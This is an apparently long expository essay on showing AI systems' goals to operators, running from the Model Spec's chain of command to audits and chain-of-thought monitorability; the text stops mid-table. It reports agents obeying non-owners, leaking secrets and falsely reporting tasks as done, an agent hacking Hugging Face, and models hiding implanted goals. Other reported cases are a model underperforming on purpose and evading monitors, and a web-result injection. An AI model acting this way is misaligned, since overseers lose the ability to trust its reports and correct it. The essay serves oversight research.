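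These systems usually need designers to write a reward for each objective. *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Luan and Jia, 2025) uses comparisons to learn the rewards instead. A teacher sees two short stretches of behaviour and a set of weights, and says which stretch is better under those weights. The method then learns a separate reward for each objective. The user still has to supply the weights. The comparisons also seem hard for a person to make, for example when judging two drives with speed weighted at 0.7 and comfort at 0.3. Before a display labels one of the learned rewards "comfort", someone should check that it rises when passengers are more comfortable.

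### Robots that name what they are unsure of

A robot that learns from demonstrations may be missing a priority altogether. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of a person showing a robot arm how to carry coffee across a table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and the cup passes a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't determine whether the laptop doesn't matter or the person wasn't paying attention to it.

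The method looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, since people tend to keep a feature steady when they are attending to it. It compares this variation with the variation in simulated demonstrations, both when the demonstrator attends to the feature and when they ignore it. The robot then names the feature it is unsure about ("I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop") and asks for more demonstrations.

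Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. The robot named the feature in one condition, showed them its current behaviour in another, and only asked for more demonstrations in the third. When the robot named the feature, the new demonstrations improved the learned reward by 0.021 on average, on a scale where 1 is the full range of possible results. In the other two conditions, the learned reward got slightly worse (by 0.016 and 0.018).

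The improvement depended on how the robot used the new demonstrations. After naming a feature, it could assume that people were attending to that feature and give more weight to new evidence about it. Without this extra weight, naming the feature didn't improve the learned reward either. With the same weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. The robot also always named the correct feature, so the study doesn't show what happens when it names the wrong one.

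Naming the feature directed people's attention to it. Participants overwhelmingly said they had emphasised it, whereas those who watched the robot's behaviour often misidentified the problem. Naming the feature didn't reduce the workload participants reported, and only five of the twelve preferred this condition.

Merker and colleagues suggest that the robot could first ask whether the feature matters. The delivery robot could ask, "Should private rooms affect the route?" Answering would take a few seconds, and if the answer is no, nobody needs to demonstrate another trip.

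## Written priorities in language models and agents

A language model's priorities are easier to read in one way than those of a robot that learned from reward, because people write many of them in ordinary sentences. But these sentences are spread across several places, and the operator usually sees only some of them.

Suppose a language model runs the delivery desk in the post room. People send it messages, and it picks a route and sends out the robot. Its written priorities come from four places:

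| Place | Who writes it | Example | Can the operator read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour document | The company that made the model | Prefer actions that people can undo | Yes, if the company publishes it |
| System prompt | The building's managers | "Keep the robot out of private rooms" | Often not |
| Request | The operator | "Take this blood sample, fast" | Yes |
| Plan or task list | The model | "Collect the sample, then take route A" | Only if the screen shows it |

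OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. According to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI writes it mainly for people and secondarily for the model. One purpose is to let readers tell whether a behaviour is a fault or a policy. In one of the Spec's examples, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should simply write it. Asking the user to justify the business on ethical grounds first would violate the Spec, so a user who gets that reply can tell that OpenAI didn't intend it.

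### Whose instruction wins

Instructions can conflict, so OpenAI ranks them by authority and calls the arrangement the chain of command. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* give the order that the company adopted in September 2025:

1. **Root:** rules in the Spec that nobody can override in any conversation
2. **System:** further rules that developers and users can't override
3. **Developer:** instructions from whoever builds an application on the model
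4. **User:** the user's requests, and defaults that only an explicit request can change
5. **Guideline:** defaults such as tone, which the model can adjust to the context

The delivery desk's system prompt belongs at the developer level, despite its name, because the building's managers wrote it. A hard rule outranks a user's request for help making a bomb, but a user can override a weaker default against abuse by asking the model to make fun of them.

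Normally, text that the model finds while working has the least authority. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) reproduces an example in which a model looks up a basketball score and one of the web results contains an instruction to email the user's conversations to a stranger. The model should ignore this instruction and report the score. In October 2025, OpenAI added that a model may sometimes treat such text as having authority, if this fits what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects. For the delivery desk, a notice reading "Lift 1 is broken, use lift 2" would presumably qualify, but one reading "Leave all parcels in room 9" would not.

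On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions, so they need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. OpenAI still sets the limits, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within both, as Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes. To be faithful, the model should work out what all three parties want rather than obey to the letter, and use its judgement when it isn't sure.

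This should help in unforeseen cases, but it also makes answers harder to predict from the text. A reader who knows that the managers banned private rooms can't be certain whether the model will interpret the ban as meant to cover emergencies.

CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* (2026) compares OpenAI's updated guidelines with Anthropic's approach of guiding its Claude models with a written "constitution" of principles, partly to make their values more visible. Values such as "care" and "human agency" describe what a good answer should respect. To understand a refusal, though, a reader usually needs the chain of command, which sets out whose wishes the model should follow when two people want different things.

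### Working out why a model refused

Suppose the operator writes, "This is a blood sample. Take the fastest route. Private rooms are fine." The desk replies that it can't use route B and offers route A, which takes ten minutes instead of six.

By the chain of command this is correct, because the managers' instruction outranks the operator's. But an operator who can't see the system prompt has several explanations to choose from:

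| Possible source of the refusal | Who can change it | What the operator should do |
|---|---|---|
| A hard rule from OpenAI | OpenAI | Deliver the sample by hand |
| The managers' system prompt | The managers | Ask them for an exception |
| A default of the model | The operator | Permit private rooms explicitly |
| A mistake by the model | Nobody needs to | Report it and try again |

The operator can set the third explanation aside, since they have already given explicit permission. (If the model has ignored it, that is a mistake.) Knowing the order of authority doesn't separate the other three, and rewording the request over and over is a poor way to find out. One more sentence in the reply would do it:

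> The building's managers don't allow deliveries through private rooms. This rule was last changed on 3 October. Route A takes 10 minutes. The facilities office can approve an exception.

Suppose the managers had also written, "Deliver medical samples as fast as possible." The chain of command ranks the people who state priorities, so it doesn't settle a conflict between two instructions with the same authority. The model has to decide how much delay to accept to stay out of a private room, without any instruction on how to weigh the two priorities.

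If the managers gave their reason, as in "Keep out of private rooms, because people hold confidential interviews there", the model and the operator could judge whether a blood sample justifies an exception, as with Clancey's tetracycline rule.

### What the documents leave open

OpenAI doesn't claim to have a rule for every case. For side effects, for example, the Spec it described in March 2026 listed considerations that the model has to balance against finishing the job quickly and well: minimise irreversible actions, keep actions in proportion to the goal, avoid bad surprises, and prefer what people can reverse. According to Infobae, the October version gives clearer guidance on authorisation and on trade-offs between goals.

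OpenAI thinks even a capable model needs more guidance than "be helpful and safe", because intelligence alone doesn't determine which trade-offs to make between values. With only that rule, people would also lack specifics to argue about, such as which content the model should refuse to produce. I see no reason to doubt this. At the delivery desk, for example, a more intelligent model still wouldn't have the information it needs about how much the managers value a private room.

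OpenAI also uses worked examples and says it often picks hard prompts close to an important boundary. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compares the October version with its predecessor and objects that many of the new examples are too easy, because the considerations in them all favor the same answer. Such examples don't teach the model or the reader what to do when those considerations conflict. Similarly, a robot's choice of a route that is both the fastest and the quietest doesn't show whether speed or quiet has priority. Mowshowitz still considers most of the line edits improvements and finds the two versions similar in philosophy and practice. OpenAI has invited comments on the new values and trade-offs, and says that public criticism led to many changes in earlier versions.

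A clear document can also describe behaviour that the model doesn't yet show. OpenAI usually writes the Spec for the model it expects to have within three months. It lists four reasons why its models fall short:

- Training may lag behind changes to the Spec.
- Training may accidentally teach something that contradicts it.
- No training can cover every situation.
- A model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, and then behave differently elsewhere.

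OpenAI responded by publishing Model Spec Evals, a set of test scenarios meant to cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible with a few examples each. The company reports that newer models comply better, and that a small part of the improvement comes from judging older models by newer policies. The tests can show which sections a model tends to break, but with so few examples per statement, an operator can't learn much from them about how a model will handle an unusual request. CNA reports that OpenAI said again, after the October rewrite, that its current models don't fully reflect the Spec.

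### Do people want to see the system prompt?

Most companies keep their system prompts confidential because a published prompt may help people get around safety rules or give away the company's methods. Some also instruct the model not to reveal its prompt. Anthropic and xAI, the maker of Grok, publish some of their prompts.

Neumann and colleagues collected 1,309 official and leaked system prompts, 1,107 of them from chatbots that people had built for a single purpose. They sorted the contents into seven topics, including the model's role, style, safety rules and values. Then they asked 109 people what they thought of some examples.

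| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Do you want some transparency about system prompts? | 68% definitely, 21% in some situations, 11% no |
| When? (several answers allowed) | 60% at first use, 55% after an update, 55% in the settings |
| Do you want some influence over them? | 79% yes, 13% no, 8% would rather know how the prompt is designed |

People who answered "in some situations" often mentioned sensitive data, or legal, medical and financial advice. Others wanted to see the prompt when the model refused an innocent request. The operator with the blood sample is in that position.

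On average, participants ticked 5.1 reasons for transparency and 1.6 reasons against it. The most popular reasons in favour were trust and learning about the system's abilities and limits. More than half saw no personal reason against it, and those who did mostly mentioned too much information and impracticality. However, the two lists weren't equally attractive, since one of the reasons against was "Seeing prompts might highlight inconsistencies I'd rather not think about", which few people would admit to. When the researchers asked about general arguments for secrecy instead, over 90% of participants accepted at least one, though most of them still wanted transparency. About 73% considered security risks a valid concern, and 57% said the same of misuse.

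These are the stated wishes of people who used AI often and rated their own knowledge of it at 62 out of 100 on average. Nobody had to judge an answer with and without the system prompt, so the survey can't show whether seeing the prompt helps. There is some reason to doubt that it does. Neumann and colleagues cite research suggesting that users can't yet tell how a system prompt affects a model. The nine prompts they collected from Anthropic also average 11,714 characters, or roughly 2,000 words, which few operators would read before sending a parcel.

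Participants tended to want the full text in the settings and a summary at the start of a new chat, which suggests a compromise. Similarly, only 8% wanted to edit the prompt without restrictions, while 20% wanted to set preferences and 15% wanted to choose from ready-made options. One participant said they wouldn't feel confident about how their changes would affect the quality of the answers.

Some participants feared that companies would use hidden prompts to serve their own interests. OpenAI has publicly committed never to use system messages to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. But users can't check this unless they can see the messages, and the commitment doesn't cover products that other companies build on OpenAI's models.

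A displayed prompt also needs a date, so that users comparing two answers can tell which instructions applied to each. In July 2025, after Grok had produced racist and hateful posts, xAI blamed unauthorised changes to the system prompt. According to its public record of the prompt, the company deleted a line on 9 July that encouraged politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, added a similar line on 12 July, and on 15 July told Grok to base its answers on independent analysis instead of the stated beliefs of Elon Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

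### What builders of agents think people need

For *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 people at one large technology organisation who had built systems in which several language-model agents work together. Eight had technical jobs such as software development, and five had jobs such as product management or design. The researchers asked participants what transparency meant to them and grouped the answers by theme.

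The builders wanted a lot of detail for themselves. One wanted to know what information an agent had each time it made a decision, because wrong information could get in at that point. Another said a log should record which information the agent fetched, which tool it chose, why it did both, and what messages the agents sent each other. For ordinary users, they mostly suggested only a short account of how the system works, its strengths and weaknesses, and its limits. One remarked that companies rarely publish a list of what a product can't do. People who worked with sensitive data also needed a record for auditors.

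The delivery desk would need all of these. An operator with a late sample wants to know the goal, the route and the reason for that route. A developer investigating afterwards wants to know that the desk read an old notice about lift 2. An auditor may want to know who allowed the robot into a private room.

The participant who described the "catch-22" thought that transparency was essential for trust in the long run, but that customers first wanted proof that the system worked. Another said that developers usually start thinking about transparency when something goes wrong. By then, the record that would explain the fault may not exist. One participant thought it was too early for transparency aimed at a broad public.

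That doesn't fit well with the survey, in which 60% of participants wanted information at first use. But the builders were describing what they expected customers to ask for, and the survey participants had just read an explanation of system prompts and their risks. The interviews are better evidence of what builders need than of what users need, and the 13 interviewees all came from one organisation and may share its habits.

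### Plans, assumptions and questions

An agent that works for an hour makes many decisions that its operator never sees. In September 2025, OpenAI added two principles for agents to the Spec. An agent should stay within an agreed scope, which covers permitted actions, intermediate goals and costs, as a consultant does under a contract. It should also keep side effects small and disclose any that people can't reverse. For the delivery desk, an agreement of this kind might look like this:

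> **Goal:** Deliver the blood sample to the far end of the building by 10:30.
> **Assumptions:** Lift 2 works (checked at 10:02). Private rooms are off limits.
> **Plan:** Take route A, leaving at 10:10 and arriving at about 10:20.
> **Will ask before:** entering a private room or delaying another delivery by more than five minutes.

An operator can correct any line without rewriting the rest. The assumptions matter most, because the operator may not realise the model has made any. In the October 2026 Spec's example about comparing job offers, the model may use a priority the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it shows this and lets the person correct it. Someone who wanted predictable hours last year because of a small child may now care more about pay. If the model applied the old priority without saying so, its ranking would look like a judgement about the jobs alone.

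According to Infobae, users can ask the model to argue from a particular point of view, but it shouldn't adopt one just because it predicts they would like to hear it.

Since March 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking has been able to present a plan at the start, so users can redirect it while it works. OpenAI says this produces results closer to what users need with fewer follow-up messages, but its release note gives no figures.

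*GRASP* (Srivastava, Khojastepour and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that writes down its priorities separately from its steps, in one list of hard constraints and one of soft guidelines. Users can add entries to both lists, and the planner adds more from the task description. It then develops plans along different strategies, usually two to four. A language model scores each plan from 0 to 100, and the planner uses the one with the highest score.

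An operator could learn from the two lists, for instance, that the program had turned "try to avoid the lobby" into a hard constraint. But the final step weakens the distinction between the lists, because the published formula selects the highest-scoring plan even if it breaks a constraint. A display should therefore mark any broken constraint as well as show the score.

The method was designed to address a known weakness of language models, which perform worse as instructions become longer and more layered. On scheduling problems with more than one task, it raised accuracy by up to 16.7 percentage points over asking a model for a plan directly. Srivastava and colleagues built the system to run without a person checking the plan, and the gain in accuracy doesn't show whether a person could check it more easily.

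### When agents depart from what is written

In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks using and trying to break six agents that had email accounts, chat channels and control of their own virtual computers.

 The agents ran on two language models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5. Each had an owner, whose instructions were supposed to come first.

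Some agents nevertheless obeyed people who weren't their owners, and some disclosed sensitive information. One agent, which had no tool for deleting an email, disabled its email program to protect a secret, without properly checking that the secret was gone. In several cases, agents reported that they had finished a task when the state of the computer showed otherwise. An operator who relied on the agent's task list would have seen unfinished tasks marked as done.

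The researchers were looking for failures, so their eleven case studies show what can happen but not how often. They also describe unsuccessful attempts, including some in which agents resisted manipulation. An order of authority works only if the agent knows who is speaking, and Shapira and colleagues point out that a displayed name isn't proof of identity. At the delivery desk, for example, anyone could type that they are the facilities manager.

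The agents often asked for detailed instructions even when their owners had told them to work alone, although faulty scheduling software, which an update partly fixed during the study, may have contributed to this. Yet they couldn't reliably recognise when a task was beyond them or when they should defer to their owner. Because an agent that asks many questions may still miss an important one, it's safer for the operator to list in advance the actions that need approval.

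Goals can also change during a long run. These agents kept their operating instructions in text files, which their software, OpenClaw, added to the model's input at every turn. Owners could read the files, but the agents could edit them. When the record of a conversation grew too long, OpenClaw prompted the agent to save anything important and then compressed the record. An instruction the owner gave only in conversation could therefore be lost if the agent didn't save it.

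Suppose the delivery desk starts the week with "Keep out of private rooms" in its file. On Tuesday somebody approves an exception, and the desk notes, "Private rooms are fine for urgent parcels." By Friday, another edit has shortened the line to "Private rooms are fine." Anyone who opens the file then will find a clear priority that matches what the robot does, but no sign that the managers never agreed to it. The display should show the original instruction beside the current one, with the date and author of each change, and only the managers should be able to edit the original.

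A model may not follow an instruction even when the instruction stays the same. OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that an agent had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. CNA cites this as an example of a model breaking rules to pursue an assigned goal. The October Spec includes new guidance on supporting human oversight and correction, and OpenAI says it is exploring training methods to help models absorb the principles.

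It is better not to rely on the model's compliance for the most important limits. The owners in Shapira and colleagues' study could give an agent read-only access to a calendar. Similarly, the building's managers could write "Never enter the server room" in the robot's system prompt and also not give it a key. The operator's display should distinguish the written rule from the locked door, because the door will stop the robot even if the model misreads the rule.

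## Checking that the stated goals drive the outputs

A robot's screen can show weights of 1 per minute, 5 per collision and 2 per private room while something else determines its route. Stated goals are the goals and priorities that a system or its makers display or publish. Operative goals are those that best explain what the system does. When the two differ, a clear display does harm because the operator judges each route by priorities that did not determine it.

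A planner's stated goals usually differ little from the goals that drive its outputs, because the program computes with the weights shown on the screen. But many planners stop searching once they find a route close to the best, and old code may add penalties that nobody lists. A robot trained with rewards may not have learned the priorities its makers rewarded, and a language model may not follow its written instructions.

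### How a correct reward can teach a wrong goal

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated this gap in trained agents. In a video game called CoinRun, their agent earned points only for reaching a coin, which was at the right-hand end of every training level. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. They call this goal misgeneralisation, where an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but acts as if it had a different goal from the one its makers rewarded.

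A screen that showed "10 points per coin" would have described the training accurately but misled users about what the agent had learned to do. The delivery robot could fail in the same way. If every private room in its training buildings had a closed door, it may have learned to avoid closed doors rather than private rooms. In a building where people leave their office doors open, it would then drive through the offices while its display still showed "2 per private room".

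In another test, the agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. The researchers then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. Training had rewarded colour and shape together, so an operator could not have predicted from the reward which one the agent would follow.

The CoinRun agent had one component that chose its moves and another that predicted its reward, and the two learned different substitutes for the coin. In a system built like this, reward bars drawn from the predictions could show a goal that doesn't guide the system's moves.

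More varied training helps. Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. Training usually maximises the average reward, so a rare situation in which the wrong goal fails hardly affects the result. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) instead minimises the worst regret, which is the gap between the best possible reward in a situation and the reward the agent gets. The paper proves that this rules out goal misgeneralisation in its formal setting, while approximately maximising the average doesn't. In grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust, but they didn't always find the policy that the proof calls for.

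### Change a priority and compare the result with a prediction

The simplest check is to change a stated weight after working out what should happen. For routes A and B, the predictions are:

| Change | Total for A | Total for B | Predicted route |
|---|---|---|---|
| A minute counts 1.4 | 17 | 17.4 | A |
| A minute counts 1.6 | 19 | 18.6 | B |
| A private room counts 0.8 | 11.8 | 11.4 | B |
| All three weights doubled | 26 | 30 | A |

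Suppose the robot stays on route A when each minute counts 1.6. This may be because the planner accepts any route within 5% of the best, and A is about 2% worse. The tester should try a bigger change, such as 3 per minute, which gives 33 for A and 27 for B. If the robot still takes A, the setting on the screen probably isn't connected to the planner.

Doubling all three displayed weights, as in the last row of the table, should not change the robot's route, so a change is evidence of a hidden penalty. Suppose old code adds a penalty of 3 for the lift on route A, and no display lists it. With the original weights, the robot takes B because B's total is 15 and A's is 16. When the tester doubles the displayed weights, the lift penalty stays at 3, so A's total becomes 29 and B's becomes 30, and the robot switches to A.

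A tester can delete or reverse a line in a language model's system prompt, then repeat the same request several times because the answers vary. If the delivery desk avoids private rooms both with and without the managers' ban, the ban isn't the reason it avoids them.

If a robot learned from a fixed reward, a tester can't adjust the weight on a goal without retraining the robot. The tester can change the situation instead, as Langosco and colleagues did by moving the coin. Opening the office doors would show whether the delivery robot avoids private rooms or closed doors.

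### Infer the weights from past choices

The second check uses the robot's log. Suppose the robot states a cost of 1 per minute yet takes route B, although B totals 15 by the stated weights and A totals 13. At least two explanations fit:

| Explanation | Total for A | Total for B | What the trip record would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| A minute really counts more than 1.5, say 1.6 | 19 | 18.6 | Three private rooms on B |
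| The robot's map had one private room on B | 13 | 11 | One private room on B |

The priorities are wrong in the first case, and the problem context is wrong in the second. The robot chooses B in both cases, so its choice alone doesn't show which is wrong, and somebody has to record the map and weights it used at the time. Saving only the current map isn't enough, because the building's staff may have corrected it since.

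Suppose the record shows three rooms, which rules out the second explanation. On another trip, the robot rejected a route that would have saved three minutes, with the same expected collisions but three more private rooms. If a room counts 2, a minute must count less than 2. Together, the two trips put the weight of a minute between 1.5 and 2, which excludes the stated weight of 1.

A different room weight can't explain both trips. If a minute counts as 1 and a collision as 5, taking B requires a room to count as less than 1, but the refusal requires it to count as more than 1. A different collision weight can't explain both trips either, because it would have to be negative. So if only one stated weight is wrong, it is the weight for minutes.

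This reasoning assumes that the planner picks the route with the lowest total. If the planner may be faulty too, Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies, and no number of choices will show which goals drive them. Even with a perfect planner, *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that observed behaviour can't reveal the exact reward function, because many functions lead to the same choices. Observing choices in varied environments still helps. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that rewards inferred from sufficiently different environments can carry over to new ones, even when the inference hasn't fully determined them.

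When a system's training examples fit several goals, more examples of the same kind don't help it identify the intended one. *REVEALE* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) describes a self-driving car that learns from a driver who always stops for people walking dogs. The car might learn to stop for people, for people with dogs, for people or dogs, or for any object, including a plastic bag. All four goals fit every example because no dog appears alone. In the paper's experiments, the standard methods stopped improving after 128 examples in the simpler problems and 1,024 in the harder ones.

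The proposed remedy is to have the car show how much each feature contributes to its reward in a familiar situation. A low figure for "dog" reveals the problem before the car meets a dog on its own. The person then picks the better of two such explanations, and the car updates its reward. With one type of explanation, the car reached the best possible average in the dog problem (−2.6, against −6.1 without explanations). With another type, which showed how much a feature mattered but not whether it counted for or against stopping, the average fell to −13.5, worse than with no explanations.

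Inferring a language model's priorities requires observing choices that have consequences. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) points out that most studies only ask models what they would prefer. In its own experiments, on twenty models from ten companies, each model had to carry out the task it had chosen. The paper also cites earlier work that found a substantial gap between the values models state and the actions they take.

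Asking a model how heavily it weights each factor is quicker, but its answers are only partly accurate. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices using particular weights, then asked them how much each factor counted. The reported weights correlated with the actual ones at 0.54 and 0.50, accounting for about 29% and 25% of the variation. These correlations are well above chance, but an operator couldn't rely on such reports to tell a weight of 1 from a weight of 1.6. Training the models on examples of accurate reports made their answers more accurate.

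### Choose test cases that a wrong goal would fail

In an ordinary week of deliveries, the right and wrong goals may lead to the same route on every trip. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, work out how to design a short "driver's test" that tells the two goals apart. They count a robot as aligned with a person if every policy that is best by the robot's reward is also best by the person's, even if the two rewards use different weights.

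The test is a list of comparisons. For each one, the tester subtracts the results of the option the person prefers from the results of the other option. For A and B, this gives −4 minutes, +0.4 collisions and +2 private rooms. The robot passes if its own weights turn these differences into a positive total cost:

- Weights of 1, 5 and 2: −4 + 2 + 4 = 2, a pass
- Weights of 1.2, 4 and 3: −4.8 + 1.6 + 6 = 2.8, also a pass
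- Weights of 3, 5 and 2: −12 + 2 + 4 = −6, a fail

Many comparisons are redundant, because a robot that passes some is guaranteed to pass others. In one example, a robot on an island gains 50 points for reaching a green square, and loses 1 for each white square and 50 for each blue square of water. Two comparisons are enough to verify any robot in this example. One checks that it prefers finishing to wandering over white squares, and the other checks that it prefers white squares to water.

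The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The robot must choose rationally, its reward must be a weighted sum of features the tester knows, and it must reveal its weights, its reward or its preferences. If the tester can only watch what the robot does, no test can prove alignment, because the robot might act differently the next time it is in the same place. Tests based on well-chosen actions were still nearly perfectly accurate in small grid worlds.

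People also find it hard to state what they want. In a driving simulation, Brown and colleagues built tests from preferences between pairs of drives. The best tests were 100% accurate with a simulated person, and one needed only six questions. Accuracy was 72% in a first pilot with real people's preferences.

### Audits of models that conceal a goal

A language model may answer every test question acceptably and still pursue a goal other than its stated ones. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and had teams audit it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to 56 models. Each model had one of 14 implanted behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country, and was then trained not to admit it.

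The auditor was itself a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. After each investigation it named ten possible behaviours, and the audit counted as a success if any was right. Audits by ordinary conversation succeeded only about a third of the time, even by this generous standard.

| Auditor's tools, in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
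| Many prompts that make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many replies that the auditor begins and the model finishes | 51.6% |
| Changes to the model's internal state meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The best tools helped by supplying many prompts. The same three techniques gave no advantage over chat when the auditor had to write its own prompts. Tools that read or changed the model's internal state helped a little on the easiest models to audit and hardly at all on those trained on example conversations. Some of these tools produced useful evidence that the auditor overlooked or misread.

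The best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time with models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but its advantage was much smaller with models that had learned from examples. A goal that arises by accident, as in CoinRun, seems closer to behaviour learned from examples, the harder case, because nobody has written a description of it for the model to repeat. So an audit that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model has no hidden goal.

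### Look for the goal inside the network

Researchers can look for a goal in a model's internal activity instead of inferring it from behaviour. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) gave a model lists of two to four small programming tasks, such as checking whether a word is a palindrome. They identified 122 attention heads that carry information about the next task. Attention heads are the parts of the network that bring in information from earlier text. The researchers then fed the output of these heads into a second run of the same model and asked it to describe the task in words.

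The descriptions matched what the model did next about 60% of the time at the end of the previous line of code, and over 90% of the time by the indentation of the new line. To check that the signal influenced the output, the researchers transplanted it from a Python program into a C++ program. Transplanting the signal from the indentation made the model carry out the same task in C++ about 87% of the time.

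The model seems to reread the instructions as it works, compare them with the code so far, and do what remains, rather than hold the task in memory. When the researchers replaced the information that a wider set of 250 heads took from the task description, the model switched to the replacement task 94% of the time. This is direct evidence that the written instruction drives the output, at least for tasks of this kind. If the same holds for the delivery desk, anyone who can edit the instructions partway through a job can redirect it.

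However, "check for palindromes" is a step, and an operator usually wants to know about priorities, such as how much delay to accept for a private room. The method has not been shown to identify priorities. It was also much less reliable outside programming. Across 39 tasks in which the model had to infer a rule from examples, the descriptions matched the right rule 36% of the time. The rate was over 80% for opposites and under 20% for translation into Spanish or German.

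Internal activity might also help show whether a system has the wrong goal or the wrong map. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) studied a language model that moved through a grid towards a target. The researchers decoded a rough map from the network, including the approximate positions of the model and the target, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with that map. If a similar method worked on the delivery robot, it could show whether the robot's map had one private room or three on route B when it made its choice, though the decoded map might be too rough to tell.

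Anthropic also reads a part of Claude's internal activity that it calls the J-space, which it thinks serves as a shared workspace for the rest of the network. The company reports that this has caught Claude noticing a test without mentioning it, deliberately fabricating data, and pursuing a hidden goal. Anthropic had planted that goal in training, so it knew what to look for. The first result also matters for every test described above, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it.

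### Does written reasoning reveal the goal?

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This looks like the easiest place to find out what goals a model is pursuing. If the delivery desk writes, "The sample is urgent, but private rooms are off limits, so route A", an operator will take that as its reason for choosing route A.

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, distinguish three ways in which such text can be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer:

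- The model settles on an answer first and then writes a justification. To test for this, researchers add a hint that changes the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it.
- The model needs the extra computation that comes with writing, but the words don't describe that computation. Researchers alter the reasoning and check whether the answer changes as it should.
- The exact wording carries hidden information. Researchers paraphrase the reasoning and check whether the model does worse.

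No single test covers all three. The problem also occurs in practice. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) summarizes earlier research that found models can leave out the true causes of their decisions.

*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) uses a measure closer to an operator's needs. A second model reads the first model's reasoning and answer, then predicts how the first model will answer a slightly different question. An operator could test the delivery desk in the same way, by reading its reasoning about printer paper and predicting its route for a blood sample. If the predictions are often wrong, the reasoning isn't a good guide to the desk's priorities, even if it sounds sensible.

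A developer who shows that a model's reasoning is faithful hasn't shown that it is useful to a monitor, and the reverse is also true. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports two case studies on three open models. The first, about security flaws in software, found signals inside the models that influenced their answers, but a monitor did no better than always guessing the most common result, even when it was given the correct answer. In the second, a monitor could tell when a hint from an authority had changed a model's answer, but seven kinds of internal analysis failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change.

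The newest models have made this checking harder. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) stated that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks.

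These findings come largely from tests that instructed Astra to evade its monitors, so they show what it can do rather than how it usually behaves. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary text, which suggests that evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. That is encouraging, but if the flagging relied on the chain of thought, part of the difference could arise because Astra's reasoning reveals less. OpenAI concludes that auditors need other methods besides reading the chain of thought.

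According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind says Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than past models, though still legible and informative. Anthropic's audits consistently find some unfaithful reasoning, but less of it in more powerful models. The three companies use different tests and none publishes full faithfulness results, so nobody can rank their models on this.

Written reasoning is still worth keeping. OpenAI has said that its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face if it had been running. The delivery desk's screen should label the reasoning as the model's own account and show next to it what other records can confirm, such as which notice about the lifts the desk opened and which doors the robot went through.

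## Testing whether users judge outputs better

A display can state a system's goals accurately without helping operators spot bad outputs. A designer can test whether it helps by showing operators a mix of outputs that the designer knows to be good or bad and counting how many of each they accept. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls accepting incorrect advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance.

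### Three displays and 100 routes

Suppose operators judge 100 routes that the delivery robot proposes, 20 of which are bad. One group sees only the route, and two other groups each see a different display of the robot's goals and context. The figures are invented.

| | Bad routes rejected | Good routes rejected | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
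| Route only | 8 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 80 |
| Useful display | 15 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 2.0 | 87 |
| Persuasive display | 4 of 20 | 2 of 80 | 0.20 | 0.025 | 1.1 | 82 |

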